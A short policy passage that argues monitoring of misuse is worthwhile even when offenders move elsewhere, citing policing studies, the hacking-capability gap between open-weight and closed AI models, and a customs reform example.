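Intensive monitoring is pointless only if it displaces at least as much harm as it prevents, and most enforcement studies have not found that. Blattman and colleagues counted nine studies of hot spots policing with more than 15 control places. Six reported diffusion of benefits and three reported displacement.

Monitoring can also be worthwhile when every offender moves to another tool, if that tool is worse. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. If hackers have to use open-weight models, defenders have those months to find and repair weaknesses, though the delay helps only if they use it. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking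 skills, for this kind of defensive work.

The opposite mistake is to ignore displacement because crime seldom seems to move to the next street. Online offenders can usually move more easily than street dealers. The Philippine customs reform probably lost money even though small shipments fell. The bank records and victim surveys that measure harm on a monitored service can often cover its substitutes too, so a planner who expects little displacement can check for it at modest extra cost.
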